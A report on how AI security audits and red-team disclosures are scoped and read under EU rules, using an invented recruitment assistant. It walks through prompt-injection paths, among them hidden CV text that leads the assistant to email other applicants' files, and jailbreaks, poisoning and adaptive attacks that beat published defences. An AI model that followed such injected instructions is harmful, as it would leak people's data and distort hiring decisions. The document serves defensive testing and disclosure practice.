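# Security audits and red-team disclosures for AI tools: what they should contain and how EU regulators may read them

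## What these documents are and which EU rules they meet

Security audits and red-team disclosures describe how someone tried to break a computer system, what failed and what the developer changed afterwards. Software companies have written them about ordinary programs for decades. AI tools can be attacked in more ways, because a language model can take instructions from almost any text it receives, so an attacker may need neither programming skill nor access to the company's machines.

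The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires some developers to test their products against attack and keep records of the tests. Others test voluntarily, because customers ask for it or because they want to find weaknesses before someone else does. A developer's legal duties depend on what the tool does and who built which part of it.

### Four documents that people confuse

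A security audit report records the weaknesses an auditor finds in a structured examination of a system's design, code and behaviour. The auditor may be an employee or an outsider, and works within an agreed scope. The developer's managers and engineers read the report first, and large customers often ask to see it before they sign a contract.

Writers on AI policy also use "audit" for a much broader review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts to check the safety and security claims of whole leading AI companies, with access to non-public information about how those companies protect their models and make safety decisions. A firm that sells one office tool will rarely buy such an audit, but the paper's advice on the report still applies. The report should cover the scope, the level of assurance (how much confidence the auditor's access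 and methods can support), the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. Boards and executives get the full text, regulators get it in some cases, and everyone else may get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. An audit report with no date and no version number is therefore hard to use.

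A red-team report is narrower than an audit report and more of a narrative. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs attack a system as an adversary would. The law firm CMS, in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the name to Cold War exercises in which the US military simulated Soviet attacks, with the attackers as the red team and the Americans as the blue. The testers write the report, mainly for the engineers who must fix the flaws they found. An auditor can report a weakness without exploiting it, whereas a red team reports whether its attacks succeeded. A failed attack, even after two weeks of trying, is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because the next attacker may be better or luckier. With generative AI, the testers often look for any prompt that produces harmful output. CMS counts plagiarised text and breaches of data protection law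 among the harms, so a red-team report can cover many problems that a security engineer would not consider security issues.

Outsiders are most likely to have seen system cards, which are developers' own public accounts of how they tested a model and what they found, written for customers, researchers and the press. *Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 guide to such cards, treats the known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful part, since an organisation that adopts the system can then add its own protections. Companies use the name loosely. *Blueprints of Trust* counts 22 system cards from Meta, many of which explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see, while the cards from OpenAI and Anthropic report safety tests, and Google mostly uses the term "model card". In the 100 model cards behind the *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), technical categories of information appeared more than 90%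 of the time, but safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time, so a card may well contain little about attack results.

A vulnerability advisory describes a single flaw. The software's maker usually writes it, sometimes with the researcher who found the flaw, for the people who run the software and have to act on it. It gives the affected versions, the severity and the fix. For a hiring tool, the maker might write that instructions hidden in an attached file can make versions before 3.2 send e-mail, and advise users to install 3.2 or switch off automatic sending.

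The contents of these documents overlap. An audit can include a red-team exercise, a system card often summarises one, and either an audit or a red-team exercise can find a flaw that later needs an advisory. Companies title these documents inconsistently, so it helps to check who wrote each one and for whom.

Any of the four can be pre-emptive, meaning that the developer publishes it before an incident or an official request forces disclosure. The same facts in a letter to a regulator after a data breach would be a defence. Publishing first helps the developer's credibility because nobody compelled it to be candid, but also hurts it because the developer alone chose what to test and what to leave out. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that public information on AI in general rarely lets an outsider see whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

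### The tool and the model inside it

This report uses one invented product as its example throughout. A small company in the EU sells a recruitment assistant to employers under its own name. The assistant reads CVs, ranks the applicants for each vacancy and emails them, and the employer's recruiters can override the ranking. The assistant runs on a language model owned by a large AI developer, which the small company pays for access.

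The large developer makes a model, the trained program that turns input text into output text. The small company uses that model to build a tool, which the AI Act calls an "AI system". The tool consists of the model plus everything the company has added, such as the standing instructions, the database of applicants, the connection to a mail server and the screen on which a recruiter approves a shortlist.

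The law gives each business a role, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even if it is free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The small company is the provider of the recruitment assistant, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. The large developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and fit into many different products. The Act also calls the small company a "downstream provider" because it builds a model into its own system. The applicants, whose careers and personal data are at stake, are neither providers nor deployers.

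Good test results for the model show little about the tool. The large developer can test whether its model refuses to write malicious code, but not what happens when a stranger's CV reaches a model that has access to 4,000 other applicants' files and can send e-mail, because that setup exists only in the small company's product.

There is much less public evidence about AI tools than about models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, which are tools that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. These figures cover only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2025, and some companies surely test more than they publish. The index leaves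 out tools built for a single field, such as hiring, and favours products with many users or a large company behind them. Small vendors of specialised tools probably disclose no more than the companies it covers.

### Four ways to attack the recruitment assistant

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the tool reads. For example, a job applicant could add a line to a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to rank this candidate first. The recruiter wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text and may follow it.

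In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. A recruiter asks the assistant to drop everyone over fifty, and it refuses. The recruiter then asks for the same list as part of a short story about a fictional hiring manager, and the assistant provides it. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse because both work through words. A jailbreak gets the tool to break the rules its maker set for users, whereas the prompt injection in the CV makes it act against the user. Measures against one may do little about the other. A company can train or dismiss recruiters, for example, but not applicants.

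Data poisoning happens earlier, while a system is learning. If the small company tunes the ranking on records of past hiring decisions, someone with access to those records could add a few hundred false entries in which graduates of one college always got the job. The assistant would then favour that college, though no single CV or e-mail would look wrong.

The last type is the theft of confidential data. For example, an outsider emails the assistant, poses as an applicant who has lost some paperwork, and receives another person's salary history in reply. Prompt injection is one way to steal data, so a single event can be both, as when a hidden line in a CV makes the assistant forward other people's files. A report on such an event is incomplete unless it records both the method and the damage.

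### Three legal groups

The AI Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose and models by their capabilities, not by how easily someone can attack them. Three categories matter to a developer that has test results.

High-risk AI systems must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. Recruitment is on that list, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. According to the Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can review and override the result, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. A tool is exempt if it only organises the information in CVs into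 a searchable database or only sends e-mails to acknowledge applications. The recruitment assistant does all these things, and the ranking makes it high-risk. Borderline cases are less certain because the Commission's fuller guidance, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is still a draft.

The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate models. Article 55 requires providers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice set out the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these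 models.

The better view is that the large developer keeps the duty to test such a model, while the small company is responsible for the assistant that runs on it. CMS suggests that a company takes on those duties itself if it offers the public a chatbot built on such a model. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions, under which a business that builds someone else's model into its product is the provider of a system.

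This report treats every other AI tool as an ordinary digital product. If the small company also sold a program that summarises staff meetings, that program would normally belong in this group. Most AI tools do. The Commission's overview puts most AI systems at limited to no risk, and the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places most AI in the Act's lowest tier. The Act sets transparency duties for some of these tools, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are dealing with AI, but these duties do not require testing against attack. The main security rules for this group are the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, and data protection law. Both can also apply to high-risk systems.

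No general EU duty obliges a developer in any of the three groups to publish a red-team report. Article 55 comes closest, but it covers conducting and documenting tests, and a provider can do both and keep the report private until the AI Office asks for it. The AI Act does require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that summary doesn't show how well a model withstands attack. Advisories are a partial exception, because the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to disclose flaws once they have fixed them. Otherwise, a developer that publishes its test results has usually chosen to, or has promised to in a contract or a code.

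### When the rules apply

In the summer of 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original schedule.

| From | What applies | Who feels it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | The large developer |
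| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines | The large developer |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III | The small company and the employers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | Nobody |

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

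Providers of high-risk systems have more time to comply, but they may spend much of it without the standards meant to show them how. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists one standard, on quality management, as finished by October 2026, with the rest still in development. The new deadlines apply even if the standards are late again, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

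The small company may also benefit from a grace period. If it lawfully puts the recruitment assistant on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, those rules will apply to the assistant only once its design changes significantly. This exemption probably won't last for years, because the model inside the assistant will go out of date, and replacing it could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

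## Stating what was examined: scope and threat model

Once the small company replaces the model inside its recruitment assistant, its old test results apply to a product it no longer sells. Readers can notice this only if the report's scope statement identifies exactly what the testers examined. The threat model, which normally follows, sets out what the product must protect, who might attack it, and by what routes.

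Security firms tend to put the scope and threat model near the front of a report. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a review by the security firm Trail of Bits of the system behind some of WhatsApp's AI features. It lists the targets and coverage first, then the trust zones, threat actors and threat scenarios, before the findings. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a short list of findings means the product is secure or that little was tested.

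### The scope statement, entry by entry

Suppose the small company hires outside testers for two weeks in October 2026. The scope statement starts with the product version, say 3.1, and the exact model version. It lists the model separately because the large developer can change it while the small company's code stays the same. Model developers often sell access under a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which stays fixed to one version. If the assistant uses the general name, the testers should record which version they tested each day.

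The report should also state the configuration, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. Adding one sentence to the prompt can create or remove a protection. If the company doesn't want attackers to read the prompt, it can instead publish a hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review of WhatsApp's AI message summaries by the firm NCC Group, describes an arrangement in which an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps a log of prompt hashes.

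The list of connected tools has to include their permissions. The entry "e-mail" is too vague, because an assistant that drafts messages for a recruiter to approve is much safer than one that writes to any address unprompted. IT Brief New Zealand describes the same problem in its coverage of a study of coding agents by Alex Plaskett of NCC Group. An action can be normal in a project that the programmer has marked as trusted, but a serious issue before the project is marked that way. In the example, the assistant can read all 4,000 applicants' files, change their ranks and send acknowledgements without approval. The testers should take this list from the running system, since the manual may be out of date.

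The statement should include the dates of the test and the environment in which it was run. Using a copy of the assistant filled with invented applicants keeps real people out of the test, but the copy's settings may differ from those of the live product.

The last item is the list of exclusions, with reasons. Bakos Lang and colleagues are unusually frank about theirs. They left out the services of Cloudflare and several other suppliers, as well as the outside code the system depends on, and they warn that the code at launch may differ from the code they read. The small company might exclude the large developer's servers because its contract forbids attacks on them, and data poisoning because version 3.1 doesn't yet learn from hiring records. The reasons matter because an attacker will ignore the contract, so the route through the servers stays open and untested, whereas the poisoning route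 doesn't exist until someone adds that kind of learning.

The client and testers normally agree on the scope and threat model beforehand, in rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the client define the scope and the threats that matter most, and that the testers contribute their experience. The client can therefore leave out the part it is most worried about, which is a good reason to read the exclusions first.

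### A threat model for the recruitment assistant

A threat model begins with the assets, meaning whatever an attack could damage or steal. Here they include the applicants' files, the ranking, because people get or lose jobs based on it, and the employer's e-mail account, because a forged message sent from it would look genuine. NCSC (2026), a risk assessment by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, lists identifying key assets among the immediate priorities for public bodies. It also singles out AI agents that work with elevated credentials.

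Entry points are the places where someone can put material into the system. The assistant's entry points are the CV upload, the e-mail inbox, the recruiters' chat box and the small company's own administration page. For each one, it helps to list what an attacker could reach from there. Insinuator's *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test that did this with an AI e-mail client. The testers took the position of a stranger who can only send the victim a message, which is nearly the position of a job applicant, then listed the data the model could read and the tools it could use. They eventually hid instructions in an e-mail, and the model obeyed them even if the user never interacted with the message.

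A trust boundary is where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) divided Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, into two zones: the user's machine, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history created paths between the zones, and the testers built five attacks on those paths. In each attack, the user asked for a summary of a web page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker.

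The recruitment assistant has a boundary between applicants and the employer's records, another between the employer and the large developer's servers, and a third where e-mail leaves for the outside world. An attack path is a route from an entry point across such boundaries to an asset. Here is one for a CV with hidden instructions:

1. An applicant uploads a PDF. A line in white text tells the assistant to add the other candidates' salary histories to its acknowledgement e-mail.
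2. The assistant converts the PDF to plain text. The colour disappears, so the hidden line now looks like the rest of the CV.
3. The assistant passes the CV to the model together with the system prompt. Both arrive as text in a single input, and the model may take the hidden line for an order.
4. The model searches the applicant database. The database checks the assistant's permissions, which cover all 4,000 files. The applicant has no such permissions, but nothing checks for that.
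5. The mail server sends the reply, because acknowledgements need no approval.

The small company could block this path by flagging invisible text during conversion, limiting the search to the applicant's own file, or sending acknowledgements from a fixed template. The third step in the path is the hardest to secure because the model's input contains both trusted and untrusted text.

SRLabs' *AI Security* argues that prompt injection needs three conditions to cause damage: private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. This is a good quick test for data theft, and the path above meets all three conditions. But the test is too narrow for a hiring tool, where a hidden line that says "rank this candidate first" does its damage by changing the shortlist, without using anyone else's data or sending any out.

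The model also needs attackers, with an estimate of what each knows and can reach.

| Attacker | Knows | Can reach | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That software screens the CVs | CV upload, e-mail | A higher rank |
| Outsider posing as an applicant | A real applicant's name | E-mail | That person's file |
| Recruiter | How the assistant reacts, from daily use | Chat box, all the employer's applicants | A shortlist that the rules forbid |
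| Employee of the small company | The system prompt, code and settings | Nearly everything except the model's internals | Data to sell, or revenge |

The applicant's row may be too optimistic, because if the small company offers free trials, an applicant can open an account and rehearse the attack on the same product. Testers should assume that at least some applicants will do this.

### What the catalogues cover and miss

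A team that works from memory will miss attacks it has never seen, so most teams also consult a public catalogue. The largest is ATLAS, published by the American non-profit MITRE. It describes techniques for attacking AI systems and groups them by tactic, the attacker's aim at that stage. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends assessing the catalogue for threat modelling, because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to find the techniques attackers most depend on, which are the most useful ones for a defender to block.

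ATLAS also helps set priorities, because each technique now carries a grade for the evidence behind it, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A grade of "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A report that cites ATLAS should give the version, because the catalogue changes fast. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, up from 66 a month earlier, and mentions another update in February 2026. Arpashree's *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* finds a gap in ATLAS's coverage of attacks specific to MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. Arpashree writes for a vendor of agent security, which has something to gain from such gaps, but the claim is plausible because the technology is so new.

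OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes shorter lists. The 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. It also includes excessive agency, giving a tool more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. A separate top ten for agents, released in December 2025, adds hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of an agent's identity and poisoned memory. These lists suit a small company that has an afternoon for the exercise. But a team can tick all ten headings without noticing that two modest weaknesses can be used in sequence to carry out the CV attack above.

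The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, is more academic. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers both generative models and older predictive systems, such as a classifier trained on hiring records. It is thorough on data poisoning but has much less on the ordinary software around a model.

NIST's taxonomy provides a name for the hidden line in the CV, indirect prompt injection, and a way to describe the applicant's position. OWASP's lists highlight the permissions that make the injection harmful, and ATLAS helps to lay out the steps from injected text to stolen data. All three are general, so anyone writing a threat model still has to work out how a manipulated shortlist would harm a rejected applicant. None of them is an EU standard, and the planned European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN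 18282, is still a draft.

### A published audit of an AI assistant

A real audit shows how much a scope can openly leave out. In *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026*, Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues (2026) examined ExpressAI, a chat assistant that its maker advertises as private by design. The assistant runs in enclaves, sealed-off computing environments meant to keep even the operator from reading users' conversations.

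Five testers from the Berlin firm Cure53 spent a total of 22 days on the audit in March 2026. They had the source code, the documentation and a test copy of the website. The work covered five areas: the application code that runs in the browser, the services behind it, the enclaves, the encryption, and the cloud infrastructure. The testers read code, tried attacks on the test site and checked permissions. They classed six of their 19 findings as vulnerabilities, three of them High severity, and the other 13 as weaknesses that were harder to exploit. Two of the 13 turned out to be false alarms.

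One of the High findings is a concern for anyone who accepts CVs as Word documents. The testers uploaded a Word document with a manipulated styles file, which normally defines fonts and headings. A flaw in the library that reads Word files let the document corrupt the settings of the surrounding program. The program then sent its requests for the AI model to an address that didn't exist, and the model disappeared from the users' menu. In OWASP's terms this was a supply-chain problem. The attack exploited the library rather than the model, so safety training would not have prevented it.

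The report does not mention prompt injection or jailbreaks. The testers checked how the application handled database queries written by the model and studied the boundary between the application and the software that runs the model, but they record no attempt to manipulate the model itself through its input. Leaving this out may have been sensible, because the client's main promise was privacy through encryption, and an injected instruction can do less when the assistant can't send data anywhere. But the report doesn't list exclusions, so readers have to guess the reason. The scope section gives the file names of the source archives but no version number for the product or its models.

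The number 19 also doesn't mean much outside this scope. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group recorded 21 findings on WhatsApp's message summaries after 115 person-days. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the firm's summary of its own review, lists 28 issues in the broader system that includes the summaries. Trail of Bits may have been more thorough, examined more, or split one problem into two entries where NCC Group wrote one.

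### The argument over narrow tests

The ExpressAI audit covered the system but not the model's behaviour. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams usually make the reverse mistake. In their account, red teaming began as a critical thinking exercise in which a team challenged the assumptions behind a plan. With generative AI, it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, and it neglects how models, users and other software interact.

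They propose red teaming at two levels, each informing the other. Tests of the model continue, while a second effort examines the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. This second effort includes questions that nobody can answer by prompting a model. For the recruitment assistant, a red team at the first stage would ask whether employers need an AI ranking at all. During design, it would consider whether recruiters will stop reading CVs once they have a score, and at retirement it would ask who deletes the 4,000 files.

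The paper relies on existing literature and contains no measurements of its own, but other sources give it some support. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about traditional cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported work on agreeing the terms of a test, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the traditional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Commercial testers may do better than the research literature, though the ExpressAI audit fits the pattern. SRLabs reports that the easiest way into the AI deployments it has tested was something mundane, such as an account with too many privileges. This claim comes from a page that advertises the firm's services and includes no client data, but it is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' point that attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it involves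 AI.

The argument for a narrow scope is mostly about cost. Red teaming takes a lot of skilled labour, and Sinha and colleagues, who also want tests of whole systems, accept that testers must concentrate on the highest risks. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that no review could be exhaustive even with more time. A narrow test is also easier to repeat after a fix, and it usually points to something the company can change. Most small vendors could not run a seven-stage programme with ethicists and policy experts, and an outsider would struggle to check whether it had achieved anything. Majumdar and colleagues concede some of these points. They expect coordination to be difficult, doubt that every cybersecurity practice will transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and say that much of the necessary tooling has yet to be developed.

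The two positions are compatible if the threat model is wide and only the tests are narrow. Mapping every path an attacker could take into the recruitment assistant might take a few days of meetings. The small company can then pay for tests of the two or three worst paths and list the others as untested. A narrow scope misleads when the threat model is as narrow as the tests, for example when a team tries 5,000 prompts on the model and never considers the program that opens the CVs.

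### When a scope statement goes out of date

Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025, before its launch, and published its account the following February. In between, several research groups reported serious vulnerabilities in the browser, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. One was Brave, which makes a competing browser. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* presented Brave's research as part of the company's effort to build its own browsing agent. Brave's attack relied on instructions hidden in web pages, the same general method Trail of Bits had used in April.

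The published account of the April audit doesn't give the version of the browser or the model, so an outsider can't tell whether the auditors missed this weakness, Perplexity's fixes fell short, or a later change introduced it. A later dispute was just as hard to settle. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, the security company SquareX says that Perplexity silently updated Comet after SquareX had demonstrated an attack, while Perplexity calls SquareX's research "entirely false". A public record of versions and changes would at least have narrowed the disagreement.

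An unannounced change of model matters because small differences can decide whether an attack works. One of the Comet attacks included a fake system warning with three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Results from an old model are therefore weak evidence about a new one, which may well resist attacks that worked before and be vulnerable to others that failed.

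Permissions can change without a new version number. Suppose an employer's administrator ticks a box that lets the assistant send rejections without approval. The code, the model and the system prompt stay the same, but a hidden line in a CV can now get a rival candidate rejected by e-mail before any recruiter looks at the application. The small company's audit covered the default settings, which this employer no longer uses. The company should tell its customers which settings the testers examined, and warn them when they switch to settings outside that range.

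A change to the tool can affect some audit results and leave others valid. A new model undermines the prompt-injection and jailbreak tests, but a review of the code that controls database access still holds if that code hasn't changed. A new permission means the attack paths need another review, even if the model responds to the old test prompts in the same way. The scope statement can list in advance which changes void each group of results. To catch these changes, the small company can log the model version with every reply, compare current permissions with the audited list, and rerun a fixed set of attacks whenever either differs.

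## Recording the attacks and measuring how often they succeed

If the small company reruns the same attacks after every change, it can compare how often they succeed from month to month. Suppose its testers send the assistant 400 CVs containing hidden instructions, and 12 of the attacks succeed. An employer deciding whether to buy the assistant can learn little from that result unless the report explains what counted as success, who wrote the CVs and which protections were on.

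### What the record should contain

For this one test, the testers could write down the following.

| Entry | Test of the recruitment assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal of the attack | The assistant e-mails any part of another applicant's file to an outsider |
| Attackers | Two testers and an attack program, with the version of the model it runs on |
| Instructions to the attackers | Full text in an annex |
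| Attempts | 400 CVs: eight techniques, 50 wordings of each |
| Adaptation to the defence | None; the testers wrote all the CVs before the first run |
| Safeguards | Default settings: no filter for invisible text, no human approval of acknowledgements |
| How success was judged | A language model compared each outgoing e-mail with the other applicants' files |
| The judge's errors | A person confirmed all 12 successes and found no missed ones in 100 of the 388 failures |

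The attack's goal needs the most care. A leaked salary is easy to recognise, but a manipulated ranking isn't, because the assistant may rank the same honest CV fourth on one run and sixth on the next. The testers would have to run each CV several times with the hidden line and several times without it. They should also decide beforehand how many places a candidate must gain for the attack to count. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires testing against thresholds set in advance.

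The attacks also have to suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, whose score can mislead if the test prompts have nothing to do with banking. If the small company sent its assistant 400 requests for bomb-making instructions and nearly all of them failed, it could publish an excellent result, but employers would learn nothing from it about the safety of their applicants' data.

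Testers should run the attacks both with and without safeguards such as the invisible-text filter. The run without the filter measures how often attacks succeed against the model alone, and the run with it measures how often they succeed against the product customers receive. If a company publishes only the second figure, readers can't tell how much the protection depends on the filter, which matters to any employer whose administrator can switch it off.

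### The arithmetic of the attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, under stated conditions. For the recruitment assistant, 12 of 400 attempts succeeded, a rate of 3%.

Another 400 CVs of the same kind might produce nine successes or 16. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2% here, so the true rate could plausibly be just over half the reported rate or almost twice it.

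An attacker can usually try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt can still mean a substantial chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n attempts. At 3% per attempt, an employer who receives 20 hostile CVs faces a chance of 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. The two ends of the interval give roughly 30% and 65%.

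A result of zero needs the same treatment. Zero successes in 300 attempts can't rule out a true success rate of about 1%, because at that rate 300 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

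All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often false. Suppose all 12 successes came from one of the eight techniques, which therefore worked in 12 of its 50 attempts, or 24%. An applicant who knows that technique would almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts, while one who knows only the other seven might never succeed. The 3% average describes neither applicant. The interval is also too narrow, because the 400 attempts tested only eight ideas.

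Published results show how much the formula can overestimate the success of repeated attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the next model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the measured figure was 78.6%. This is probably because some test scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so repeating attacks on the hard ones achieves little.

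The formula overstated the danger in those tests, but it understates the danger when the attacker learns from each failure. Testers can avoid both errors by measuring repeated attempts directly and publishing the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. They should also repeat the whole exercise, since Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rate may differ from one session to the next.

### Attackers who change their approach

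The 400 CVs are a fixed test, because the testers wrote them all in advance. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, sees what fails and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

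The 12 defences worked in four ways. Some added warnings or reminders to the model's instructions, and some trained the model on known attacks. Others put a separate filter in front of the model, or ran a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues attacked them mainly with programs that repeatedly propose attacks, score how close each came to succeeding, and revise the more promising ones.

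On AgentDojo, a public test bed of simulated office tasks, two of the prompt-based defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks. Both let through more than 95% of the adaptive program's attacks. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71% of the time.

The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the program.

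Unlike a job applicant, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their program received the filter's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. An applicant without a trial account sees only whether an interview invitation arrives. But keeping the details of one defence secret protected it only modestly. The program beat that defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with it.

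A better objection is that Nasr and colleagues measure whether someone can break a defence and deliberately ignore how much effort it takes. A filter that takes an attacker two days to get past may be good enough when the attacker stands to gain only one interview, at least until someone shares the working attack online. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They object to treating a good score on a fixed test as proof of security, and the evidence for that objection is hard to dispute.

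Defences have improved since. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a November study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They trained small models to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen as known weak spots. Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones, but 10% after 250 tries is much better than most of the 2025 defences achieved, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

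The same study suggests that a large collection of successful attacks may contain few distinct techniques. Two automated tools attacked one small model. The first produced 7,132 successful attacks and the second 4,282, and the researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection. At worst, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. With only 40 tasks, the 95% intervals overlap (about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%), so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. A report that cites thousands of attacks should also give the number of distinct techniques.

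Large public competitions have produced similar results. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. They breached all 13 leading models tested. The full account (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing institutes, so developers can hardly dismiss it as a rival's publicity. With that many attempts, at least one breach of every model was almost inevitable, so the success rates for each model are more informative.

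### What the testers are told

Attackers' results also depend on the instructions they receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in almost every respect. Some were a single sentence, others were more than 500 words long, and some never explained what would count as harm.

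The researchers took five real sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model adapted each set to three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each version, and a standard program refined them. The researchers tested every prompt on each of five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results.

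| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad type of harm / narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

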